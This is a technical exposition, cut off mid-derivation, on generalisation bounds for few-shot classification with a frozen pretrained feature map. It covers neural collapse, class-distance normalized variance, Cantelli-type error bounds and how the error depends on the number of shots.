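# Generalisation bounds for classifying new classes from few examples with a pretrained feature map

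## Classifying new classes with a frozen feature map

Few-shot classification is the task of recognising categories from a few labelled examples of each, often just one or five. These are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so practitioners take a network already trained on many other categories, remove its last layer and leave the rest unchanged. The remaining layers turn any input into a list of numbers, its feature vector. A very simple rule can then classify new inputs by comparing their feature vectors with those of the labelled examples.

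It is not obvious why this works well, since nobody trained the network to tell the new categories apart. One line of theory explains it with generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on the method's expected error based on how tightly each class clusters in feature space and how far apart the classes lie. Galanti, György and Hutter made the first version of the argument in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021). They replaced it with a stronger version in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2026.

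### One task from start to finish

Mini-ImageNet, a common test bed, is a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with 100 classes and 600 images of each, at 84 by 84 pixels. Researchers split it by class, with 64 classes for pretraining, 16 for validation, and 20 held out for testing. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) used this split in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, with five new classes per task and one or five labelled images of each. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) still reports its results in this format.

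*Discriminative k-shot learning using probabilistic models* (Bauer, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) includes full class lists that illustrate the problem. The 64 source classes include jellyfish, French bulldog, unicycle, wok and pipe organ. The 20 new classes include lion, dalmatian, school bus, vase and electric guitar.

Pretraining is ordinary classifier training. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) trains a convolutional network on the source images, with a linear last layer that has one output per source class. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The last layer is then removed, and the remaining network is the feature map $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $p$ numbers. In the networks of Galanti and colleagues, $p$ is 256. Larger networks have longer vectors. For example,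 *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of 512 or 2,048 numbers from residual networks and 768 or 1,024 from vision transformers. After pretraining, $f$ stays frozen.

Now draw five of the 20 held-out classes. There are 15,504 ways to do so; suppose the draw gives lion, dalmatian, school bus, vase and electric guitar. For each of them draw $n$ labelled images, the shots, and average their feature vectors. This average is the estimated centre of the class:

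$$\hat\mu_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{ci}),$$

where $x_{ci}$ is the $i$-th shot of class $c$. With $n=1$ there is nothing to average, and the centre is simply the feature vector of the only lion available. A test image then goes to the class with the closest estimated centre:

$$h(x)=\arg\min_{c}\,\lVert f(x)-\hat\mu_c\rVert .$$

The nearest-centre classifier computes only five averages from the new classes and adjusts no weights. Other rules can use the same frozen features, and some do better. In *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning*, Galanti (2026) names ridge regression and logistic regression as likely improvements, and explains that the theory uses nearest centres because they make the geometry easy to see.

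Accuracy on a single task depends heavily on which classes and images are drawn. Lions and school buses are much easier to tell apart than two breeds of dog, and in a one-shot task, one unusual photograph can put a class's centre in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues therefore draw 10,000 tasks, classify 15 test images per class in each, and report the average accuracy.

### The transfer error

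The theory needs the idealised version of that average. For this purpose a class is a probability distribution over inputs: "lion" is the distribution $P_{\text{lion}}$ from which photographs of lions come. Classes in turn come from a population $\mathcal D$ of such distributions. The transfer error of a feature map is

$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathbb E_{P_1,\dots,P_k\sim\mathcal D}\;\;\mathbb E_{S_1\sim P_1^n,\dots,S_k\sim P_k^n}\;\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbb 1[h(x)\neq y]\big].$$

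The bracket on the right equals 1 when the classifier makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is averaged three times. The outermost average is over the choice of $k$ classes. The middle one is over the shots, where $S_c$ is the set of $n$ labelled examples of class $c$. The innermost is over the test input $x$, which is drawn from the distribution $P_y$ after its label $y$ is chosen uniformly from the $k$ classes.

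Because the transfer error is an average over tasks, it guarantees nothing about any single task. A transfer error of 10% is compatible with no errors on half of the tasks and a 20% error rate on the other half. The definition also treats $f$ as fixed, although $f$ depends on the random choice of source classes and source images. The bounds account for that randomness separately, by holding only with high probability over the source data.

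The benchmark average is also a less precise estimate of $\mathcal L(f)$ than its confidence intervals suggest. Wang and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.2 percentage points, but all 10,000 tasks reuse the same 20 classes. The intervals cover only the variation between tasks drawn from those classes, and a different set of 20 could change the average by more than 0.2 points.

Galanti and colleagues connect the pretraining to the new classes by assuming that the $\ell$ source classes and the $k$ new classes are all drawn independently from the same population $\mathcal D$. Without some such assumption, there would be no reason to expect features fitted to jellyfish and woks to help classify lions. The assumption is otherwise undemanding, as Galanti points out, because the learner need not know $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D$ need not have any particular mathematical form. It is quite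 plausible for mini-ImageNet, whose 100 classes are a random selection from ImageNet, but much less so for a network that trains on holiday photographs and then has to classify X-rays.

The assumption makes the source data a two-level sample, with $\ell$ classes drawn from the population and $m$ examples drawn from each class. Papers in the field use conflicting letters for such quantities (Wang and colleagues, for instance, write $K$ for the number of shots and $C$ for the number of new classes), so it helps to fix the notation.

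| Symbol | Meaning | In the mini-ImageNet task |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | number of new classes | 5 |
| $n$ | shots: labelled examples per new class | 1 or 5 |
| $\ell$ | number of source classes | 64 |
| $m$ | labelled examples per source class | 600 |
| $p$ | embedding dimensions: length of a feature vector | 256 for Galanti and colleagues |
| $f$ | feature map | the pretrained network without its last layer |
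| $\mathcal D$ | population of classes | roughly, the classes of ImageNet |
| $P_c$, $S_c$ | distribution and shots of new class $c$ | photographs of lions; the 1 or 5 labelled ones |
| $\tilde P_i$, $\tilde S_i$ | distribution and training examples of source class $i$ | photographs of jellyfish; the 600 in the dataset |
| $\mu_c$, $\hat\mu_c$ | class centre; its estimate from $n$ shots | mean feature vector of all lions; of the labelled lions |
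| $\mathcal L(f)$ | transfer error | expected share of mistakes over random tasks |
| $\delta$ | probability with which a bound may fail | chosen by the user, for example 0.05 |

### Why the classical bound gives no information

A generalisation bound limits the error on unseen data by means of quantities that one can compute or control. The textbook form, which Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, gives for classifiers with two classes, has three terms. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training examples, every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal H$ satisfies

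$$\text{true error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. The middle term corrects for the learner picking its classifier after seeing the data, which makes the training error underestimate the error on new data. The more classifiers there are to pick from, the larger this underestimate becomes. Mohri measures the effect by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best classifier in the family can match labels chosen by coin flips.

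The right-hand side of such a theorem can be so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning true but useless. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a 2022 work on neural network training, gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. A bound below 100% can also be vacuous. With five equally likely classes, blind guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so an error bound of 80% or more is no help.

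Consider what the classical bound yields for lions against school buses with five shots each, so that $N=10$, and a linear classifier on 256 features. A linear classifier splits the feature space with a hyperplane. The complexity term is at most $\sqrt{2\ln\Pi(N)/N}$, where the growth function $\Pi(N)$ is the largest number of different ways in which the family can label $N$ points. In $p$ dimensions, hyperplanes can label up to $p+1$ points in every possible way, provided the points lie in general position; the number $p+1$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family. Ten is far below 257. So $\Pi(10)=2^{10}$, and the term becomes

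$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2^{10}}{10}}=\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 1.18 .$$

The bound on the error is 118% without the last term, which adds another 39 points at $\delta=0.05$. The number of examples cancels out, so the 118% is the same for one shot per class and for any $N$ up to 257. Beyond that, the growth function rises more slowly than $2^N$ and the growth-function term starts to fall. Getting this term below 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes, takes about 9,500 labelled images, or about 75,500 with 2,048 features.

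If we replace the labels of the ten feature vectors with coin flips, some hyperplane will still separate the two groups perfectly. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that a learner free to choose any hyperplane has found a good one. The same is true of the full five-class task, which has only 25 labelled vectors at five shots.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the VC dimension of a whole network is typically at least its number of parameters, so bounds based on VC dimension need as many examples as there are parameters before they drop below 1. Freezing the feature map reduces that requirement from millions of examples to hundreds, which is still far more than the one or five available in few-shot learning.

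The nearest-centre rule avoids this problem because the shots completely determine its hyperplane, so the learner does not search over all hyperplanes. Expanding the squared distance shows that the rule is a linear classifier that picks the class with the largest value of $\langle f(x),\hat\mu_c\rangle-\tfrac12\lVert\hat\mu_c\rVert^2$. The boundary between two classes is the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment joining their estimated centres. How well this hyperplane separates the classes depends on how they are distributed in feature space. If each class forms a small cloud and the clouds lie far apart, even a centre estimated from a single image is close enough to the true one.

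A useful bound must therefore account for how tightly each class's feature vectors cluster, but five images are too few to measure this. The source classes have 600 images each, so the theory uses them to measure the clustering and extends the result to the new classes, which it can do because both sets of classes come from the same population.

### Neural collapse

The theory's reason for expecting tight clouds comes from an observation about ordinary classifier training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed image classifiers beyond the point at which they stop making mistakes on their training images. They call training beyond this point the terminal phase. Practitioners usually train into this phase because the loss can keep falling after the error has reached zero. Papyan and colleagues trained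 480 networks, of three architecture types on seven datasets, and found the same four regularities throughout, which together make up neural collapse.

- **NC1, collapse of variability.** The feature vectors of a class draw in towards the class centre until the variation within the class is negligible.
- **NC2, evenly spread centres.** Measured from their common mean, the centres approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as that arrangement permits. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With 64 classes the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/63, which puts the angle just above 90 degrees.
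- **NC3, alignment of the last layer.** The last layer has one weight vector per class, and these vectors come to point in the same directions as the centres.
- **NC4, nearest-centre decisions.** The network's own classifications approach those of the nearest-centre rule. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, tracks this property by the share of training points on which the two disagree.

By NC4, the last layer at the end of training classifies almost the same way as choosing the nearest class centre, so replacing it with the centres loses little accuracy on the source classes. NC1 and NC2 describe tight, well-separated class clusters, which make centres estimated from a few examples reliable.

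All four, however, concern the images on which the network trained. They do not cover new classes, such as lions and school buses, or new photographs of a training class, such as jellyfish. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve as collapse progressed, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set goes with worse performance on test data, both on the original task and in transfer to other tasks. Collapse on the source images can be the starting point of an argument about new classes, but is not enough by itself. Galanti and colleagues gave such an argument in 2021 for the case where there are many source classes with many examples each.

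Galanti and colleagues also had to measure variance relative to the distance between classes. Their measure, the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), is the variance within a class divided by the squared distance between the two class centres. Variance alone is not enough because it depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature vector by 100 reduces the variance within each class by a factor of 10,000, but it changes no nearest-centre decision because all distances shrink by the same factor.

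## How class separation limits the error between two classes

The CDNV is useful because it bounds how often the nearest-centre classifier confuses one class with another. The bound is easiest to derive for two classes when the classifier uses their exact centres, as if it had averaged over unlimited shots. All its mistakes then come from the spread of the test points.

### The only direction that matters

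Call the two classes $i$ and $j$, and let $d=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$ be the distance between their centres. Draw a test input $x$ from class $i$ and write $z=f(x)$ for its feature vector. The classifier makes a mistake if $z$ is closer to $\mu_j$ than to $\mu_i$, and for an upper bound it is safe to count a tie as a mistake too. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $\mu_i$ towards $\mu_j$, so that $\mu_j=\mu_i+d\,u$. Expanding the square gives

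$$\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert^2=\lVert (z-\mu_i)-d\,u\rVert^2=\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert^2-2d\,\langle z-\mu_i,u\rangle+d^2 .$$

The classifier compares this with $\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert^2$, which also appears on the right-hand side and cancels. It therefore makes a mistake exactly when $d^2-2d\langle z-\mu_i,u\rangle\le 0$, or

$$X:=\langle z-\mu_i,u\rangle\;\ge\;\frac d2 .$$

The number $X$ is the projection of the point's deviation from its own centre onto the line that joins the two centres, measured towards the other centre. The classifier makes a mistake only when $X$ is more than half the distance between the centres. Deviations at right angles to the line add the same amount to both squared distances, so they don't change the decision. For example, suppose the first class has its centre at $(0,0)$ and the second at $(1,0)$. The classifier is right about a first-class point at $(0.4,\,30)$, even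 though it is about 30 units from both centres, but wrong about one at $(0.6,\,0)$.

With 256 features, 255 perpendicular directions have no effect on this pair of classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, base their analysis on this reduction to one direction. The error on points of class $i$ is the probability that a single random number with mean zero exceeds $d/2$.

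### Total and directional variance

Let $v_i=\mathbb E\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert^2$ be the total variance of class $i$, which is the sum of its variances along $p$ perpendicular directions. The CDNV and its directional counterpart are

$$V_{ij}=\frac{v_i}{d^2},\qquad \tilde V_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{d^2}.$$

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) introduced the directional CDNV, which keeps only the variance along the line joining the two class means. It cannot exceed the CDNV, because $v_i$ sums the variance over all directions, including that line's. If a class spreads equally in all directions, $\tilde V=V/p$.

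To compare the bounds numerically, suppose two classes in $p=64$ dimensions have centres $d=1$ apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The variance per direction is 0.0625, so $V=64\times0.0625=4$ and $\tilde V=0.0625$.

Published values of the CDNV are not directly comparable, because papers combine the variances of the two classes differently. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, for instance, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) add the variances in both measures. The table lists the conventions and the value under each for the example.

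| Work | CDNV | Directional CDNV | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and colleagues, 2021 | average of the two classes | none | 4 |
| Galanti and colleagues, 2022 | class $i$ only | none | 4 |
| Luthra and colleagues, 2025 | class $i$ only | class $i$ only | 4 and 0.0625 |
| Luthra and colleagues, March 2026 | sum of the two classes | class $i$ only | 8 and 0.0625 |
| Luthra and colleagues, September 2026 | sum of the two classes | sum of the two classes | 8 and 0.125 |

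Using only the variance of class $i$ makes the ratio asymmetric, so $V_{ij}$ and $V_{ji}$ differ when one class is more spread out than the other. Galanti defends this because $V_{ij}$ concerns mistakes on points of class $i$ when the classifier chooses between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. With exact centres, the spread of class $j$ doesn't affect those mistakes. If all lions had the same feature vector and school buses varied widely, the classifier would get every lion right, and $V_{\text{lion, bus}}$ would correctly be zero, but the average of the two variances would not.

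It makes no difference whether a bound uses the variance of class $i$ or the average variance of the two classes once it averages over all ordered pairs, because both variances of each pair then have equal weight. The sum of the two variances is twice their average, so a bound of $2V$ in a paper that uses the sum can be the same as a bound of $4V$ in a paper that uses the average.

All these versions treat classes in pairs. Other measures of clustering use one number for the whole set of classes. Papyan and colleagues, for example, compared the average covariance within classes with the covariance of the class centres. A global number can be good even if two of the classes nearly coincide. A pairwise ratio also fits the proof better, because each mistake involves the true class and one wrong class.

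### From variance to error

The crudest bound uses the total variance. A projection is never longer than the vector itself, so a mistake requires the whole deviation $z-\mu_i$ to have length at least $d/2$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that can happen: if more than a small share of points lay so far out, their squared distances alone would exceed the variance. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{mistake})\le\Pr\!\left(\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert\ge\tfrac d2\right)\le\frac{v_i}{(d/2)^2}=4V .$$

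In the example, $4V$ is 16, or 1,600%, which is vacuous. The bound is so loose because it counts every point outside a ball of radius $d/2$ around the centre as a mistake. In 64 dimensions, small deviations in every direction add up to a large distance from the centre. If the classes are Gaussian, a typical point lies about 2 units from its own centre, which is four times the radius of the ball and twice the distance between the centres. But it lies about 2.24 units from the other centre, so the classifier usually still gets it right.

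Applying Chebyshev's inequality to $X$ instead removes the irrelevant directions and gives $4\tilde V$, which is 25% in the example. This still counts large deviations away from the rival centre, although they do no harm. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, leaves them out. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $X$ and choose any $c\ge0$. Whenever $X\ge t$, also $(X+c)^2\ge(t+c)^2$, and since $X$ has mean zero, $(X+c)^2$ has mean $\sigma^2+c^2$. Hence

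$$\Pr(X\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2+c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $c=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Substituting $t=d/2$ and $\sigma^2=d^2\tilde V$ yields

$$\Pr(\text{mistake})\le\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}.$$

The bound on the example's error is now $0.25/1.25=20\%$. The formula stays below 100% for every $\tilde V$, but it is below the 50% error of random guessing only if $\tilde V<1/4$, meaning the standard deviation along the line is less than half the distance between the centres. If $\tilde V$ is instead defined as a sum over the two classes, the same expression becomes $2\tilde V/(1+2\tilde V)$, the leading term in the few-shot bound of the September 2026 paper by Luthra and colleagues.

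Because $\tilde V\le V$, the error is also at most $4V/(1+4V)$. This is the best possible bound from $V$ alone, since all the variance might lie along the joining line. In the example it is 94%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from measuring the variance along that line, and little comes from Cantelli's inequality.

### Why the constant 4 is optimal

One might hope that a cleverer proof would turn $4\tilde V$ into $2\tilde V$ or $\tilde V$. Luthra and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that no proof can do so from the variance alone, because some classes reach Cantelli's bound exactly. Let $X$ take only two values:

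$$X=\begin{cases}\;\;\,d/2 & \text{with probability } q=\dfrac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V},\\[2mm] -2\tilde V d & \text{with probability } 1-q.\end{cases}$$

In the example, 20% of the points lie at 0.5, halfway to the other centre, and the remaining 80% lie at −0.125. The mean is $0.2\times0.5-0.8\times0.125=0$ and the variance is $0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.0156=0.0625=d^2\tilde V$, as required. The points at 0.5 are ties, which count as mistakes, so the error is exactly 20%. If ties didn't count, moving those points slightly further out would give an error as close to 20% as desired.

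The ratio of the worst-case error to $\tilde V$ rises towards 4 as $\tilde V$ shrinks. At $\tilde V=0.001$, the error is 0.398%, or 3.98 times $\tilde V$. Any bound of the form $c\,\tilde V$ with $c<4$ is therefore false for some class.

The worst case is a class with a main group and a smaller stray group. Something similar could happen if a fifth of the lion photographs also showed a safari bus and their feature vectors lay halfway to those of the school buses. In real classes, the whole stray group will rarely lie exactly at the boundary, where it causes the most error for a given variance. The bound still has to allow for this case because the variance does not determine where the points are.

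Earlier bounds had larger constants. With two classes and unlimited shots, the 2021 bound of Galanti and colleagues reduces to $16V$, and a lemma in their 2022 paper reduces to $12V$, part of which accounts for a safety margin. These give 64 and 48 in the example. For classes that spread equally in all directions, the 2021 paper replaces $16V$ with $16V/p$. This is already a directional bound, because $V/p$ equals $\tilde V$ for such classes, but it gives 100% in the example. The 2025 bound of Luthra and colleagues doesn't assume symmetry, and its leading term of $14\tilde V$ gives 87.5%.

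### What a known distribution adds

To get below Cantelli's bound, one has to assume something about the tail of $X$, meaning how quickly large deviations become rare. Suppose that class $i$ is a spherical Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance $v_i/p$ in every direction. Then $X$ is normal with standard deviation $d\sqrt{V/p}$. The error is exactly

$$\Pr\!\left(X\ge\tfrac d2\right)=Q\!\left(\frac{d/2}{d\sqrt{V/p}}\right)=Q\!\left(\frac12\sqrt{\frac pV}\right),$$

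where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. In the example this is $Q(2)\approx2.3\%$, about a ninth of the 20% that Cantelli's inequality guarantees.

The gap widens quickly as the spread within each class shrinks. In the next table, only the standard deviation in each direction changes. There are still 64 dimensions, and the class centres are still a distance of 1 apart.

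| Standard deviation | $V$ | Bound $4V$ | $\tilde V$ | Cantelli bound | Exact Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 6,400% | 0.25 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1,600% | 0.0625 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 0.125 | 1 | 400% | 0.0156 | 5.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.0039 | 1.5% | below $10^{-13}$% |

Halving the standard deviation divides $\tilde V$ by four and, for tight classes, divides the Cantelli bound by almost four. The Gaussian error falls much faster because it shrinks roughly like $e^{-1/(8\tilde V)}$, and each halving multiplies the exponent by four.

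This exponential behaviour also holds under a weaker assumption, such as the subgaussian tails that Luthra and colleagues mention. Subgaussian tails fall off at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. If $\Pr(X\ge t)\le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ holds with $\sigma^2$ equal to the variance of $X$, the error is at most $e^{-1/(8\tilde V)}$. The bound is 13.5% in the example and 0.03% when the standard deviation is halved.

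Galanti and colleagues prove a bound for spherical Gaussian classes as Lemma 8 of their 2022 paper. It includes a margin $\Delta$, the amount by which a point must be closer to its own centre than to the rival centre to count as safely classified. With $V'=v_i/(d-\Delta)^2$, which is close to $V$ for a small margin, the lemma states that

$$\text{error}\le\frac{3\,e^{-p/(32V')}}{(e\,V')^{p/2}}\qquad\text{if } V'\le\frac1{16}.$$

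This does not cover the example, where $V=4$ is 64 times too large. The condition arises because the proof uses the length of the deviation instead of its projection. By the triangle inequality, a mistake can occur only if the test point or one of the estimated centres is at least $(d-\Delta)/4$ from its true centre. In many dimensions, a test point from a Gaussian class is nearly always about $d\sqrt V$ from its true centre, which is less than $d/4$ only if $V<1/16$.

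Even when the condition is met, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With 64 dimensions and a negligible margin, the formula gives about $1.6\times10^{11}$ at $V=1/16$ and falls below 50% only when $V$ drops to about 0.022. At that $V$, Chebyshev's bound of $4V$ is below 9% without any Gaussian assumption, and the exact Gaussian error is below $10^{-160}$. The bound exceeds the exact error partly because it allows for centres estimated from shots, which the exact formula does not need to do, but mostly because it relies on bounding lengths. The lemma still correctly shows that the error falls exponentially as $p/V$ grows.

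Justifying the assumption of normality is harder. Galanti and colleagues point out that a finite set of training images cannot be normally distributed, so the assumption can only be about the underlying class. And 600 images of jellyfish are too few to confirm that a deviation to which the normal distribution assigns a probability of 0.003% is really that rare. The variance bounds avoid this difficulty, but they have to allow for improbable classes.

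Variance-based bounds can be pessimistic even when the classes have no long tails. Galanti and colleagues give the example of two classes in the plane whose points lie evenly on circles of radius $R/2$ around centres $2R$ apart. No point is more than a quarter of the way to the other centre, so the error is zero. Yet the CDNV is $V=1/16$, so the bound $4V$ is 25%, and Cantelli's inequality still allows an error of 11%. Counting the points near the boundary directly can give a better guarantee than any bound based on variance.

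### How $V$ can grow while the error stays small

In supervised training, neural collapse reduces the variance in every direction, so both $V$ and $\tilde V$ can become small. Self-supervised training uses no labels. It typically teaches a network to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of the same image, but it doesn't directly teach the network to give similar vectors to images of different lions. Luthra and colleagues describe a simple model in which such features separate classes well even when $V$ is arbitrarily large.

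Suppose that images have $M$ independent yes-or-no attributes, each present in half of all images. Write $t_r=+1$ if attribute $r$ is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and give each attribute its own direction $e_r$, with all these directions perpendicular to one another. The feature vector is

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{M}\frac{d_r}{2}\,t_r\,e_r+\eta+\xi .$$

Here $\eta$ is variation at right angles to all the attribute directions, and $\xi$ is independent noise. Now take the images with and without attribute $r$ as the two classes. Their centres differ by exactly $d_r e_r$. The other attributes and $\eta$ have no component along $e_r$, so only the noise contributes to the projection:

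$$\tilde V=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\langle\xi,e_r\rangle}{d_r^2},\qquad V\ge\frac{\text{total variance of }\eta}{d_r^2}.$$

As the variance of $\eta$ increases, $V$ grows without limit but $\tilde V$ does not change. In the numerical example, adding 100 dimensions perpendicular to the joining line, each with a standard deviation of 1, raises $V$ from 4 to 104 but leaves the Cantelli bound at 20% and the error of the Gaussian classes at 2.3%.

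The other attributes also raise $V$, by a total of $(M-1)/4$ if all the distances $d_r$ are equal. A feature map that can separate images by many independent attributes must therefore have a large CDNV for each attribute.

In a September 2026 paper, Luthra and colleagues reach a matching result for whitened features, which have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. For two equally frequent classes, the CDNV averaged over both is at least $(p-1)/4$. It equals this minimum when the features separate the classes perfectly along the joining line, so that $\tilde V=0$ and the classifier makes no errors. For $p=256$, this error-free case has $V=63.75$ and $4V=255$.

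The factor model assumes perpendicular directions, and a small $\tilde V$ nearly forces them. Luthra and colleagues prove this for any two independent labellings with equally frequent classes. If both labellings have two classes and the same distance between class centres, the cosine of the angle between the lines joining their centres is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$ in absolute value, where $\tilde V$ is the larger of the two classes' values in either labelling. The lines must be at least 60 degrees apart for $\tilde V=0.0625$, and at least 86 degrees apart for $\tilde V=0.001$. If the angle were smaller, differences in one attribute would spread the classes of the other along the line joining their centres, which would increase $\tilde V$.

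Variance at right angles to the line joining the two class centres is harmless only when the classifier uses the exact centres. A centre averaged over a few examples retains some of that variance, which tilts and shifts the boundary between the classes.

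## How the error depends on the number of shots

A centre averaged over $n$ examples differs from the true centre by a random vector whose total variance is $v_i/n$. In the running example of two classes in 64 dimensions, with centres 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, $v_i$ is 4. With five shots, each estimated centre is typically about $\sqrt{4/5}\approx0.9$ from the true one, which is nearly the distance between the two true centres. If the classes are Gaussian, the nearest-centre classifier still gets about 88% of test points right, because most of the error in the estimated centres hardly affects which one is closer to a test point.

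### The margin with estimated centres

Draw a test point $z$ from class $i$ and let $\varepsilon=z-\mu_i$ be its deviation from the true centre. Let $e_i=\hat\mu_i-\mu_i$ and $e_j=\hat\mu_j-\mu_j$ be the errors of the two estimated centres. The classifier is right when the difference between the two squared distances,

$$G=\lVert z-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2-\lVert z-\hat\mu_i\rVert^2,$$

is positive. Substituting $z-\hat\mu_j=\varepsilon-d\,u-e_j$ and $z-\hat\mu_i=\varepsilon-e_i$ and multiplying out gives

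$$G=d^2-2dX+2d\langle e_j,u\rangle-2\langle\varepsilon,\,e_j-e_i\rangle+\lVert e_j\rVert^2-\lVert e_i\rVert^2 .$$

The squared length of $\varepsilon$ cancels, as it did with exact centres, where $d^2-2dX$ is the whole margin. The remaining terms come from the shots. To state their sizes, let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of class $i$. Its trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance $v_i$, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances along the class's principal axes.

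| Part of $G$ | Mean | Variance | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2dX$: test point along the joining line | 0 | $4d^4\tilde V_{ij}$ | 0.25 |
| $2d\langle e_j,u\rangle$: rival centre along the line | 0 | $4d^4\tilde V_{ji}/n$ | $0.25/n$ |
| $-2\langle\varepsilon,e_j-e_i\rangle$: test noise times centre noise | 0 | $4\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j))/n$ | $2/n$ |
| $\lVert e_j\rVert^2-\lVert e_i\rVert^2$: lengths of the centre errors | $(v_j-v_i)/n$ | $2(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_j^2)/n^2$ if Gaussian | $1/n^2$ |

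Only the first row remains as $n$ grows. The third row reintroduces variance at right angles to the joining line. If a test lion deviates from the average lion in the same direction as the estimated school-bus centre deviates from the true one, the lion looks closer to the buses than it should. Such coincidences make the margin vary from point to point and from one set of shots to another, but they do not change its average.

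The parts are uncorrelated when the classes are symmetric about their centres, so their variances add. In the example, $G$ has mean 1 and variance $0.25+2.25/n+1/n^2$. The product of test noise and centre noise is a sum over 64 directions, which makes $G$ roughly normal. The error is then about $Q(1/\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}G})$. Cantelli's inequality bounds the error by $\operatorname{Var}G/(1+\operatorname{Var}G)$ without this approximation.

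| Shots $n$ | $\operatorname{Var}G$ | Error, normal approximation | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 29.6% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 12.3% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.365 | 4.9% | 27% |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 2.3% | 20% |

For Gaussian classes, the approximation is within half a percentage point of the true error in every row. The Cantelli bound drops below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, at four shots. At eight shots, the product noise $2/n$ is as large as the test point's variation along the line. For two classes with the same spherical spread, the two are equal at $n=2V$, so $V$ indicates roughly how many shots are needed before more stop helping much.

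### A bias towards the tighter class

The last part of $G$ has a nonzero mean when the two classes differ in spread. Estimating a centre adds $v_j/n$ on average to its squared distance from any test point. This increase is larger for the more scattered class, so the classifier assigns too many points to the tighter one.

With few shots in many dimensions, this bias can overwhelm the signal. Suppose class $i$ keeps its standard deviation of 0.25 per direction, so that $v_i=4$, but class $j$ has only 0.125, so that $v_j=1$. With one shot each, the average squared distance from a class-$i$ point is $4+4=8$ to its own class's shot but $1+4+1=6$ to class $j$'s. By the normal approximation, the classifier gets about 92% of class-$i$ points wrong and almost no class-$j$ points. The error on class $i$ falls to 29% at five shots, 6.6% at twenty, and 2.3% as the number of shots grows without limit.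 Making class $j$ tighter has made the one-shot classifier much worse on class $i$ and raised its average error from 30% to 46%. Subtracting $v/n$ from each squared distance would remove the bias, but $v$ cannot be estimated from a single shot.

Luthra and colleagues account for the bias in their March 2026 bounds by dividing by

$$\left(1+\frac{v_j-v_i}{n\,d^2}\right)^2 .$$

They describe this factor as mild when the variance difference is small compared with $n\,d^2$. In the lopsided example, the factor is 0.16 at five shots, which makes the bound for class $i$ more than six times as large. The bounds also require the expected margin to be positive. In this example the margin is $1-3/n$, so the bounds apply to class $i$ only with four or more shots.

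### Gaussian classes and quick saturation

The earliest bound of this kind with an explicit $n$ is by Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*. They studied prototypical networks, which learn their feature map by practising on simulated few-shot tasks, but the bound holds for any fixed feature map. It assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Write $B$ for the covariance matrix of the class centres, and let $a$ and $b$ be two randomly drawn classes. Applying Cantelli's inequality to $G$ gives

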